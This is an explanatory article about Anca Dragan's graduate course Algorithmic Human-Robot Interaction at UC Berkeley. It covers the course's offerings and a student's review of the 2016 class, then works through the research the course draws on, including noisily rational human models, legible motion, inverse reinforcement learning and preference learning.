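# Algorithmic Human-Robot Interaction (CS 294-115, later CS 287H): Anca Dragan's graduate course at UC Berkeley

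## The course: years offered, syllabus and teaching

Algorithmic Human-Robot Interaction is a graduate computer science course at the University of California, Berkeley, about robots that work with, near or for people. Anca Dragan taught it first as CS 294-115, a special-topics number, and later as CS 287H. Human-robot interaction (HRI) draws on psychology and design as well as engineering. Researchers in algorithmic HRI formulate its problems as planning, inference or learning, so the robot's calculations include predicting people's actions and working out what they want.

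Dragan has a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon and is an associate professor at Berkeley, where she founded the InterACT Lab. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group on AI alignment, lists her among its faculty (*Our People*). In an undated biography on Underline (*Anca Dragan*), she says she is on leave from Berkeley to head AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind.

### What the course asks

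The entry for CS 287H in UC Berkeley's course catalogue, *Computer Science (COMPSCI)*, opens with three questions: how a robot should move differently when a person is present, how it should learn from the user's feedback, and how it should help the user with day-to-day tasks. The course contrasts existing robotics algorithms with studies of how people and robots interact, and it looks for methods that carry over from one robot or task to another. An example would be a method that lets any arm work out when to slow down, rather than a rule that slows one particular arm near one particular workbench.

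The catalogue lists nine learning outcomes, six of them about the subject. Students should be able to use Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities as evidence arrives, to improve coordination on shared tasks, and to use optimization to generate a robot's motion around people. They should be able to compare two ways of learning from demonstration and connect the algorithms to the psychology behind them. They should also know the basics of verbal and non-verbal communication and understand why the algorithms are hard to develop. The other three are research skills: mapping the literature on a topic, presenting scientific work to peers, and criticizing the experimental design and analysis in someone else's paper.

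### The vocabulary: a robot arm and a cup

All three questions use terms common to robotics and much of AI. A robot arm that has to pass a cup of coffee to a person sitting at a table can illustrate them.

The *state* is everything about the situation at one moment that matters for what happens next: the angles of the arm's joints, the position and tilt of the cup, the position of the person's hand and head. An *action* is what the arm does in one short step of time, such as turning each joint by a degree or opening the gripper. Each action leads to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state the robot might meet, including states that never come up. "If the cup tips, level it; if the person has hold of the cup, let go" is a fragment of one. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that the arm passes through on one occasion:

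ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

Here s stands for a state, a for an action, and the small numbers count the time steps.

None of this tells the arm which trajectory is a good one. That is the job of the *reward function*, a rule that scores states or behavior, so that acting well means collecting a high total:

R(ξ) = r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁)

Roboticists often speak of cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. Suppose every step costs 1, because the person is waiting, and every step that takes the hot cup close to the person's face costs an additional *w*. A direct path to the hand takes four steps, two of them near the face, so it costs 4 + 2*w*. A detour low over the table takes six steps, none near the face, so it costs 6. If *w* is 0.5, the direct path costs less (5 versus 6). If *w* is 3, the detour costs less (6 versus 10). The costs are equal when *w* is 1. Motion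 planning is the problem of finding a path to the goal that avoids collisions. One way to solve it is trajectory optimization, in which the computer starts with some trajectory and keeps adjusting it until the total cost stops falling.

The problem so far treats the person as a fixed obstacle, but people move for their own reasons, so the next state depends partly on an action that the robot can only predict. People also watch the arm, guess where the cup is going, and reach out or lean back accordingly, so the robot's path changes what they do. The robot also isn't given the value of *w*, which depends on how much this person minds hot coffee near their face. It may have to learn that value from a complaint or a push on the arm.

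### When Dragan taught it

There is direct evidence for four runs of the course. Daniel Seita, a student in the first, published a long account of the class, *Review of Algorithmic Human-Robot Interaction (CS 294-115) at Berkeley* (2016). The catalogue lists the other three. Two of those also appear in the curriculum vitae of Andreea Bobu, a doctoral student of Dragan's from 2017 to 2023, which lists talks given in the class and a term as its teaching assistant.

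| Term | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2016 | CS 294-115 | Review by Seita, who took the class |
| Spring 2020 | CS 287H | UC Berkeley catalogue; Bobu gave a talk in the class in 2020 |
| Spring 2021 | CS 287H | UC Berkeley catalogue; Bobu was teaching assistant |
| Spring 2023 | CS 287H | UC Berkeley catalogue |

Dragan told the 2016 class that she planned to teach the course again as CS 287H. An earlier edition of the catalogue, UC Berkeley's *Computer Science (COMPSCI)* with terms up to Spring 2018, has the full entry under that number, marked "Not yet offered". A later edition lists only Spring 2020, so that was the first term taught as CS 287H. The description and learning outcomes are the same in all three editions. They were therefore written before any class was taught under the new number, and are better evidence of what the course was meant to cover than of what happened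 in any one semester.

The catalogue does not show whether Dragan taught CS 294-115 in 2015 or from 2017 to 2019, because CS 294 is a general number for special-topics courses and its entry lists the terms but not the topics. Seita, a student, expected many more students to sign up "next year", but this does not confirm that the class was held.

The record is more certain for the years since 2020. Ordinary catalogue entries list at most three terms, apparently the latest three, though entries for some courses shared between departments list more. If so, CS 287H ran only three times through Fall 2025, because another offering after Spring 2020 would have removed that term from the list. The newest edition ends at Fall 2025, so it does not cover 2026. Dragan's leave would help explain the gap after 2023, although her biography does not give the date it began.

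### The class of Fall 2016

The class was crowded for the first few weeks, with students sitting on the floor or standing by the door, and 34 remained at the end. Seita thought many of the computer science doctoral students were there to meet a breadth requirement. He described the class as a cross between Berkeley's Advanced Robotics course and its human-computer interaction course.

Lectures on standard robotics, particularly motion planning and trajectory optimization, filled much of the first half of the semester. Dragan also lectured on experimental design, which a robotics course might otherwise leave out. Unlike a shortest-path algorithm, which can be tested on a computer, a claim that people feel safer beside one motion than another has to be tested in an experiment with people. The experimenter has to decide what to measure and how to keep other differences between the groups from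 producing the result.

The lectures also covered learning from demonstration, in which a person shows the robot how to do a task, perhaps by guiding its arm through the handover of the cup, and the robot works out from the examples how to act. According to the catalogue, students are expected to compare "model-based" and "model-free" versions. As those terms are usually used, a model-free learner gets a policy directly by copying the link between state and action. A model-based learner also uses knowledge of how actions change the world, often to recover the reward function behind the demonstration and then plan for it. If someone moves the table, the model-free learner may have no example to follow, while the model-based learner can look for a new path that does well on the same reward.

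In many of the remaining classes, students presented research papers. Each paper had a PRO presenter, who spoke about it as if it were their own work, and a CON presenter, who offered constructive criticism. Several papers shared a session, and the talks tended to run long. In mid-November Seita was due to speak fourth, but the first three speakers overran and Seita's talk moved to the next class. Dragan emailed comments straight after the talk, including a complaint about text too small to read. For the last class before Thanksgiving, she replaced the presentations with small-group discussions. The other students seemed to enjoy them, but Seita, who followed the course through two sign language interpreters, could not keep up.

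Every few classes, Dragan gave a quiz in the first five to ten minutes. The questions were basic and mostly about earlier lectures, and she graded the answers minus, check or plus. She gave four regular quizzes and one make-up, which she set after the class did badly on a question about that day's reading.

The semester ended with a project. Students had four minutes each to present it and at most five pages to write it up. Seita remembers Dragan edging closer to speakers who ran over time. Projects did not have to involve a robot. Seita's used recordings of people playing Atari games to improve a program that plays them.

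### Two attested readings

The class had trouble with the paper on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward function from observed behavior. About a third of the students got a minus, a third a check and a third a plus. Seita names only one other paper as part of the course, *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, which Seita was assigned as CON presenter. Bobu gave guest talks on robots that learn from people in the 2020 and 2021 classes, but these do not show that Dragan assigned the papers they were based on.

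*Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, published in 2014 by Stefanie Tellex, Ross Knepper and colleagues, describes robots that assemble flat-pack furniture. When a robot gets stuck, perhaps because a table leg is out of reach, it asks a person nearby for help in English. "Help me" alone doesn't tell the person what to do. The researchers already had a model that takes a sentence and a scene and estimates which objects and actions the words refer to. They used it in reverse to generate requests. The robot tries out many possible sentences, uses the model to estimate how a listener would understand each one, and picks the one most likely to get the help it needs. If two white legs are in view, "hand me the white leg" is a poor request because the listener might pick up either, and a sentence that adds where the leg is lying is better. In a user study, these requests led to more effective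 help than fixed ones did. In the terms of the coffee example, the sentence is an action, and the robot chooses it for its effect on what a person believes and then does.

### What Seita would have changed

Seita enjoyed the class but had a good deal of criticism, mainly that its mix of seminar and lecture course was "really awkward". Seita thought Dragan should choose one format. A seminar should admit no more than 30 students, require applicants to explain what they could contribute, and hold speakers to their time, while a lecture course should have problem sets and a midterm exam. Seita leaned toward lectures, having generally found seminars harder to follow. That personal reason makes the preference weaker evidence of what would have suited the other 33 students, but talks running over time were a problem regardless of it.

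The quizzes were the most disputed part of the course. Dragan mentioned in class that some students thought quizzes didn't belong there, with a few saying they were "not in high school". Seita found the quizzes shallow and wanted them removed. But Seita's review also contains the best argument for keeping them, which is that students weren't reading the papers. Seita looked at every paper but mostly read the abstract and opening sections, and preferred to spend four hours the night before class on research rather than on an assigned reading. A seminar built on criticism of papers works badly if only the two presenters know the paper. Seita recognized this problem and proposed that if quizzes had to stay, the student presenters should write and grade one for every reading, to spare Dragan the work.

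Seita's last complaint was that the course was too easy, worth two and a half credits rather than the three Berkeley listed. Problem sets would have fixed this, but they would have required teaching assistants, and the remark suggests that the 2016 class had none.

By Spring 2021 the course had a teaching assistant, Bobu. Her MIT course list, *Teaching*, describes a graduate-level introduction that still combined lectures with paper presentations by students, although Seita had urged Dragan to choose between a seminar and a lecture course. Bobu wrote weekly quizzes, whereas the 2016 class had one every few sessions, and developed programming assignments, which Seita's review does not mention. She also gave feedback on project proposals, graded all the coursework and led some of the lectures. The catalogue now listed the course at four units, one more than in 2016.

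These changes address two of Seita's complaints, the light workload and the lack of problem sets, but go against the wish to abolish quizzes. Nothing links them to the review. A new permanent course with a teaching assistant might well have included homework anyway, and the changes may date from 2020 or earlier. It is also unknown whether more frequent quizzes got more students to read the papers, since no student seems to have written about the 2021 class as Seita did about the first one.

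### Related courses elsewhere

Bobu now teaches a graduate seminar at MIT, 16.460, with the same title as the Berkeley course. For Spring 2025-2026, MIT lists topics including mathematical models of people, prediction of their intentions, imitation learning, shared autonomy (in which a person and a robot jointly control a machine) and reinforcement learning from human feedback. At Carnegie Mellon, Andrea Bajcsy, who has published with both Dragan and Bobu, taught a special-topics class on interactive robotics in Spring 2024 (Bajcsy, 2024, *16-886*) and a course on algorithmic HRI that autumn (Bajcsy, 2024, *16-867*). The schedule for the Fall 2025 class, *Human Robot Interaction* (2025), runs from decision-making and Bayesian inference through the prediction of human behavior to alignment and safety, and its readings include the maximum-entropy paper that the Berkeley students had trouble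 with in 2016. Neither the MIT nor the Carnegie Mellon course is described as based on Dragan's, and the only item that the Carnegie Mellon schedule credits to Berkeley is a self-test from CS 188, an undergraduate introduction to AI. Instructors at the University of Illinois write in the university's *General Information* that they based their course, which has discussions, small projects and a final report, partly on seven existing courses, including Berkeley's Algorithmic Human-Robot Interaction.

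## Modeling people: predicting their actions and making robot motion readable

A robot arm carrying hot coffee has to predict what the person at the table will do next. It could assume that people always do what is best for them, but someone who prefers the short way round will sometimes take the long one. Much of Dragan's research uses the *noisily rational model*, also called the Boltzmann model, in which better options are likelier but no option is impossible:

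P(option) = exp(β × R(option)) / Σ exp(β × R(each option))

R is the reward of an option, and the sum covers everything the person could have done. The higher the *rationality constant*, β, the more reliably the person picks the better option. If two paths have rewards of −5 and −6 and β is 0, the person picks each path half the time, as they would whatever the rewards. If β is 1, the person picks the better path 73% of the time, and if β is 5, more than 99% of the time.

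Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, because only their product enters the formula. A robot that observes only choices therefore can't tell a careless person from one who only slightly prefers one option to another.

The model is useful for two of the course's learning outcomes, coordinating with people and planning motion around them. The papers below come from Dragan's research on these problems. There is no evidence that she assigned them at Berkeley, although a University of Chicago course lists her 2013 paper on legible motion as a spring 2026 reading.

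### Guessing the goal of an unfinished movement

The model gives the probability of a movement if the goal is known. An observer usually has the opposite problem, having seen part of a movement and wanting to know the goal. Bayes' rule turns one into the other:

P(goal | movement) ∝ P(movement | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The difficulty is that the movement isn't finished, so the observer has to consider all the ways it might continue. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, simplify this by considering only the cheapest continuation to each goal. With β set to 1, the result is:

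P(G | movement) ∝ P(G) × exp(−(C + V_G(now) − V_G(start)))

C is the cost of the movement so far, V_G(now) is the lowest possible cost of getting from here to goal G, and V_G(start) is the lowest possible cost of getting there from the starting point. The expression inside the inner brackets is the size of the detour, which is the extra cost of the whole trip compared with the lowest possible cost if G is the goal. A goal becomes unlikely when the movement would be a large detour on the way to it.

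Psychologists have found that people reason roughly like this. They expect others to act efficiently toward a goal, and infants show surprise when an action doesn't fit its goal. Studies have found the same expectation when the actor is a robot.

### Legible and predictable motion

A robot can also use the formula in reverse, choosing its movements based on what a person will infer from them. *Legible* motion lets an observer infer the goal quickly. *Predictable* motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa compare the difference to handwriting. People write clearly for others, but nobody expects neat handwriting in a private diary.

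Suppose an arm is reaching for object A, and object B stands nearby. Each lies at cost 10 from the start, and the observer thinks them equally likely. The arm can go straight toward A or swing away from B first. Partway through, the figures are:

| | Direct path | Path bending away from B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 5 | 6 |
| Lowest remaining cost to A | 5 | 5.5 |
| Lowest remaining cost to B | 7 | 9 |
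| Detour if the goal is A | 0 | 1.5 |
| Detour if the goal is B | 2 | 5 |
| Probability of A | 0.88 | 0.97 |

For the direct path, the probability of A is exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−2)), or 0.88. For the bent path, it is exp(−1.5) / (exp(−1.5) + exp(−5)), or 0.97. The bend makes A a slightly worse explanation of the movement but B a much worse one.

The bent path is, however, less predictable than the direct one. Its total cost is 11.5 instead of 10, so an observer who already knew that the arm was going to A would consider it only about a fifth as likely (exp(−1.5) ≈ 0.22).

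To generate legible motion, Dragan and Srinivasa score a trajectory by the probability that an observer would assign to the robot's true goal, averaged over the movement with extra weight on the early part. The computer starts with the most predictable trajectory and adjusts it to raise the score. The resulting motion looks like the exaggeration that animators use, although nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate.

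With two goals, swinging farther away from B can keep raising the score, however strange the movement becomes. The formula divides all the probability between A and B, while a real observer may decide that the robot is broken or doing something else. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits the trajectory's cost. In its studies with novices, optimizing within the limit made the motion more legible, but beyond it people became less confident that they knew what the robot was trying to do.

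### What people expected of a robot

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) tested whether the two properties conflict. They made videos in which a simulated dot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB and a human each reached for one of two objects that stood close together. Each character made one reach that scored higher for predictability and another that scored higher for legibility. The researchers tried to remove other clues by cropping out the human's head to hide the direction of gaze, and by keeping HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements the same in both reaches.

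They recruited 432 people online and divided them into groups. Some learned the goal, drew the path they expected, then watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. Others watched without knowing the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it.

The 2014 article by Dragan and Srinivasa reports a score that combines speed and accuracy, with zero for a wrong guess and more points for an earlier correct one. People who saw the legible reaches averaged 6.75, compared with 5.73 for the predictable ones. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The predictable reaches matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2% of the variation in the scores.

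The predictability result didn't hold for HERB. People expected the dot and the human to reach in a straight line, as the model assumed. (The article reports the human result as support, but with a p-value of 0.28, which would not be significant and may be a misprint for 0.028.) With HERB, the supposedly less predictable reach matched expectations at least as well as the direct one. Some people had drawn straight lines, and others something more like the legible path.

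The researchers asked five more people, none with a technical background, what they expected HERB to do, and each described a different movement. One thought HERB's big hand would knock over the other object if it came straight in, and another thought a robot would be more careful than a human. A third expected it to move one joint at a time. The fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth expected it to push against the other object for support.

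This is a serious problem for the method, because its formula needs a cost function that describes what the observer considers efficient. Path length is a good guess for a dot, but each person watching an unfamiliar machine may have a different cost function, which the robot would have to learn.

The experiment also used only videos. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), Dragan later tested the motions in a physical task that people did with a robot. Her results suggest that predictable and legible motion improved performance and made people trust the robot more and feel more comfortable with it.

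### Drivers who react

In these experiments the person only watches, but on a road other drivers also respond to what an autonomous car does, and a car that ignores this will be too cautious. For example, a car trying to merge into a busy lane may never find a gap if it treats the driver behind as an obstacle moving at a constant speed. The driver would probably brake to let it in.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, include the driver's reaction in the car's plan. This requires one optimization inside another:

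u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximizes R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximizes R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Here x₀ is the starting state, u_R is the car's planned sequence of actions, u_H is the driver's, and R_R and R_H are their rewards. The first line gives the driver's response to any plan the car might choose. The second gives the plan with the highest reward for the car, given that response.

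The method assumes that the driver knows the car's plan for the next few moments and makes the best response to it, without trying to influence the car in return. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) explains this large simplification. Strictly, the car and the driver are playing a game in which neither knows what the other wants and each may try to influence the other. Solving this game takes far too much computation, and people don't solve such games in everyday life anyway. The assumption is more plausible over a short period, when the driver can see roughly where the car is heading. The car carries out only the first step of its plan and then calculates a new one.

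To improve a plan, the computer needs to know how a small change in it would alter the driver's response. It can get this from the driver's reward function without trying every possibility:

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ × [∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R]

The second bracket measures how much the car's action changes the driver's incentives. The first measures how sharply the driver's reward falls when they depart from their preferred action. The more sharply it falls, the less the driver will respond to the car.

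Sadigh and colleagues learned the driver's reward from demonstrations in a simulator, then tested the method on ten people with at least two years' driving experience. The participants used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car. In the control condition, the autonomous car's reward covered only speed and avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, the researchers added a reward for a particular effect on the human driver:

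- To slow the driver down, the car merged in front. The driver's squared speed, the study's measure, was significantly lower than in the control condition (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001).
- To make the driver move left or right, the car blocked two lanes. Drivers moved significantly in the intended direction (F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001).
- To make the driver cross an intersection first, the car backed up slightly. Significantly more drivers went first (χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

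The researchers hadn't programmed the car to back up as a signal; it found this behavior by optimizing. These are strong results for a crude model of drivers, but they come from ten people in a simple simulator, each interacting with one autonomous car. The drivers also didn't behave exactly like the simulated driver the car was planning for.

Planning for only the driver's best response could be dangerous on a real road. Suppose merging is worth 5 to the car if the driver brakes and −100 if the driver doesn't, while waiting is worth 2. If the driver's reward is −1 for braking and −4 for not braking, the best response is to brake, so the car merges. But a noisily rational driver with β equal to 1 would not brake about 5% of the time. That reduces the expected value of merging to almost zero, so the car should wait. Sadigh lists planning with probabilities, instead of only the most likely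 action, as one of the next steps.

Drivers also differ from one another. In a later paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues had the car test how a driver would react, for example by inching forward at an intersection. They also found that planning for the driver's response was more efficient than treating the driver as a moving obstacle.

The same driver may also react differently over time, braking the first few times a car cuts in, then learning to speed up and close the gap. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the 2016 method and similar methods for assuming that people always react in the same way. The paper's method also predicts how the robot's actions will change the person's future behavior. In studies with 11 people near a drone and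 20 in a driving simulator, it maintained its influence across more than 25 interactions better than earlier methods did.

### When two options are nearly the same

The noisily rational model also makes mistakes in much simpler situations. If a person can walk around a table on the left or on the right, and both ways are equally good, the model gives each a probability of one half. But if the right-hand way is described as two equally good routes a few centimeters apart, the model gives each of the three routes one third. The probability of going right rises to two thirds, even though nothing about the person or the table has changed.

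*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), which Dragan co-wrote, traces this problem to the model's origins in economics and mathematical psychology, where it described choices among a few distinct options. The possible movements of a robot arm or a walking person form a continuum, in which almost every path has countless near copies, and some have many more than others.

Their repair, called LESS, divides the weight of each path by how much company it has:

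P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here s measures how similar the path ξ is to each available path ξ′, including itself. If identical paths score 1 and completely different ones score 0, the left-hand route has a total similarity of 1 and each right-hand route about 2. Their weights are 1, ½ and ½, so the probability of going left returns to one half. For continuous movements, an integral replaces the sum, and similarity falls gradually as the paths' features, such as distance from an obstacle, diverge.

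Bobu and colleagues tested this on 80 people recruited online, excluding three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a route to the left of an obstacle and an equally short one to the right, and 47.5% went left. The other group had two more routes on the right. The noisily rational model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23%, while LESS predicted no change. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the noisily rational prediction but not from that of LESS.

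The result favors LESS, but only 37 people saw the larger set of routes, too few to show that its prediction was exactly right. People also preferred one of the three right-hand routes to the other two, which neither model predicted. LESS depends on a good measure of similarity, so someone has to decide which features make two paths feel like the same choice.

### Learning to predict people from data

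A more radical alternative is to train a model on recordings of what people do, without assuming that they maximize any particular reward. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Dragan also co-authored, compared the approaches in the video game Minecraft, where an AI assistant helps a player build a house without knowing the design. Models based purely on reward predicted people's actions poorly, while models that learned by imitating human players predicted them well. The best human models for training a helpful assistant combined imitation with planning.

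But more realistic simulated people don't always train better robots. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) used simulated people to train robots for highway driving and for receiving objects from a human. Some of these simulated people followed hand-written rules, and others were models learned from data. The researchers measured how closely each resembled real people in recordings of German motorway traffic and of 13 pairs of people handing each other objects. This resemblance did not consistently predict how well the robots performed after training. Robots sometimes did better after training with different simulated people than with the same ones used in the final test. One possible reason is that a faithful simulation contains few of the rare situations that a robot could learn most from.

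The noisily rational model is still in use, sometimes as part of a larger model. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests that a robot could model a person as acting partly from habit and partly by noisily rational choice, with a separate β for each person.

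## Inferring what people want from what they do

Most of the methods in the previous section need the person's reward function, which the robot can't observe. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) reverses ordinary planning by starting with behavior, assuming that it is reasonably good, and looking for a reward that would explain it.

### Copying compared with IRL

IRL is a model-based way to learn from demonstrations, while copying them is model-free. The two methods can lead to different behavior when the scene changes. Suppose a person guides the arm from the coffee machine to the table several times, always swinging left around a vase. The next day the vase is gone, and an open laptop lies to the left. A robot that has learned only which way to move from each position swings left again and carries the coffee over the laptop, while one that has inferred a penalty for passing over objects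 plans a new, straight path.

This works only if the inferred cost applies to laptops. If every demonstration had used a bare table, the robot would have no evidence of how much the person minds coffee above a keyboard, and IRL would do no better than copying.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) favors learning a reward function when the machine has to do better than the person, when it has to work in new environments, and when people need to understand its goal. A reward function is also usually much shorter than a policy.

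### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many reward functions fit the same behavior. For example, if every trajectory has a reward of zero, the ones the person demonstrated are as good as any other. People are also inconsistent, so there may be no useful reward function that makes every demonstration the best choice. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) address both problems in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that Dragan's 2016 class had trouble with in a quiz.

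They describe each trajectory by its *features*, which are quantities that the person might care about. For a drive across town, these could be the miles of interstate and the number of left turns. The reward is a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = θ₁f₁(ξ) + θ₂f₂(ξ) + …

Here f₁(ξ) is the total amount of the first feature along trajectory ξ, and θ₁ is its weight, which the computer has to learn.

An earlier method required the learner to match the demonstrations' average feature counts. If drivers make 0.2 left turns per trip, so should the model. But many probability distributions over routes have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the averages allow and so adds no preferences of its own. The result is the noisily rational model, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(R(ξ)), with β absorbed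 into the weights. To find the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, the computer starts with a guess and moves each weight in the direction of the gradient:

gradient = average feature count in the demonstrations − average feature count the model expects

Suppose two routes are identical except that one has a left turn, and drivers take the route with the turn on two trips out of ten. With a weight of 0 on left turns, the model expects 0.5 left turns per trip. The gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the weight should fall. At about −1.39, the model expects 0.2 left turns per trip, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. If each action always has the same outcome, as on a road map, the computer can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

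A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backward from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each point. It uses these sums to calculate the probability of each turn. It then works forward from the start to calculate the expected number of times a driver will use each road.

### The taxi experiment

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, described by 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns. They divided the data into about 13,000 trips, dropped about 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, and trained on a fifth of the rest. That left 7,403 trips for testing. Given the start and end of a trip, each model had to predict the route:

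| Model | Share of route distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of the distance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choice made turn by turn (better version) | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum-entropy IRL did significantly better than every other method tested, but most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning drivers' preferences at all. The turn-by-turn model, which learned from the same trips, was only about one percentage point behind on the distance measure.

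The two models assign different probabilities when some routes share a first stretch. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them start on the same road. The turn-by-turn model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while maximum-entropy IRL gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues count the equal split as an advantage, since equally good routes should be equally likely. But if the two routes that share a road are almost the same, the equal split is the error that LESS was designed to correct.

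### Learning from a push

A person who sees the arm carrying a mug too high above the table may simply push it down. Robots have traditionally treated this as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function. The robot responds in three steps:

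1. It bends its planned trajectory smoothly in the direction of the push and treats the result as the trajectory the person wanted.
2. It changes its weights: θ_new = θ_old + α × (features of the wanted trajectory − features of the planned one), where α sets the size of the change.
3. It plans a new trajectory with the new weights and carries on with the task.

If the person wants a lower trajectory than the planned one, the weight on height falls, and the mug stays low after the person lets go. The update has the same form as the maximum-entropy gradient. Bajcsy and colleagues derive it from the noisily rational model, with simplifications that make it fast enough to use during the task. For example, the robot keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every possible set of weights.

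Ten people with technical backgrounds tested the method on a seven-jointed arm. They had to get the arm to keep a cup upright, carry the cup closer to the table or keep it away from a laptop. The learning arm required significantly less force (F(1, 116) = 86.29, p < 0.0001) and less interaction time than an arm that returned to its original path, and it did the tasks better. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other arm, but they did not find the learning arm more predictable.

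However, the researchers told the participants what to want and gave the robot only two features for each task, speed and the one that needed correcting. The study therefore shows that a robot can learn quickly from a push when it already has the right feature. If the robot had lacked a feature for the laptop, the same push would have changed the wrong weights.

### Learning from comparisons

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate, such as moving an arm with many joints or driving aggressively, and few people can put a number on how good a trajectory is. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues ask people which of two trajectories they prefer. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each answer divides the possible weights into those that agree with it and those that don't. The computer generates the pair of trajectories whose answer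 should rule out the most weights. In simulated driving, this method approached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not generate new trajectories to ask about.

The method can choose uninformative questions. If two trajectories are nearly identical, a noisily rational person picks each half the time, whatever their reward function. Either answer then halves the weight of every hypothesis, which the method scores as a large reduction even though the computer has learned nothing. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found that the method produced several questions whose options users couldn't tell apart. Choosing questions by how much information the answer should provide avoided the problem and made learning faster.

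There is no evidence that Dragan assigned the papers on pushes or comparisons at Berkeley. Stanford's *CS 333* (2022), which Sadigh taught and based partly on the Berkeley course, lists the paper on comparisons.

### One rule for many kinds of evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that all these methods can share one formula. It requires the set of options the person chose from and a way to translate each option into robot behavior. The translation is needed because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a push or a sentence.

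| What the person does | What they could have done instead | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers one of two trajectories | Preferred the other | The two trajectories |
| Demonstrates a task | Demonstrated it any other way | All possible trajectories |
| Pushes the arm | Pushed it differently | The planned trajectory, as bent by each push |
| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Stopping here and carrying on |
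| Says "avoid the rug" | Given another instruction | The trajectories that fit each instruction |

The probability of the person's choice c is then:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(each option)))

Here r is a possible reward function and ψ translates an option into a trajectory. If several trajectories fit an option, the formula uses their average reward. Bayes' rule turns the formula's result into a probability for each reward function.

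The meaning of a person's choice depends on what else they could have chosen. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still, but a person who wanted that would probably have told it to stand still. The robot has to assume which other demonstrations the person decided against, and if it assumes the wrong ones, it may infer the wrong reward.

A small example shows how much the robot's inference depends on β. Suppose the robot considers two reward functions equally likely. The first gives options a and b rewards of 2 and 0, and the second gives them 0 and 1. The person picks a.

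- If β is 1, the person would pick a with probability 0.88 under the first reward function and 0.27 under the second. The probability of the first rises to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77.
- If β is 0.1, the corresponding figures are 0.55 and 0.475, and the probability of the first rises only to about 0.54.

With the lower β, the person would have to pick *a* about eight times in a row to make the robot as confident as a single choice does when β is 1.

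The robot combines several pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, using a different β for each kind if some are more reliable. This assumes the pieces are independent given the reward. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most useful evidence at first, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

### Preference training of language models

Developers of language models use the same rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to a prompt, and a *reward model* learns to score answers from their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the most common way to train the reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula:

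P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. This is the noisily rational model with two options and β equal to 1. The probability of choosing each answer depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it. Comparisons can therefore show which answer is better but not whether either is good.

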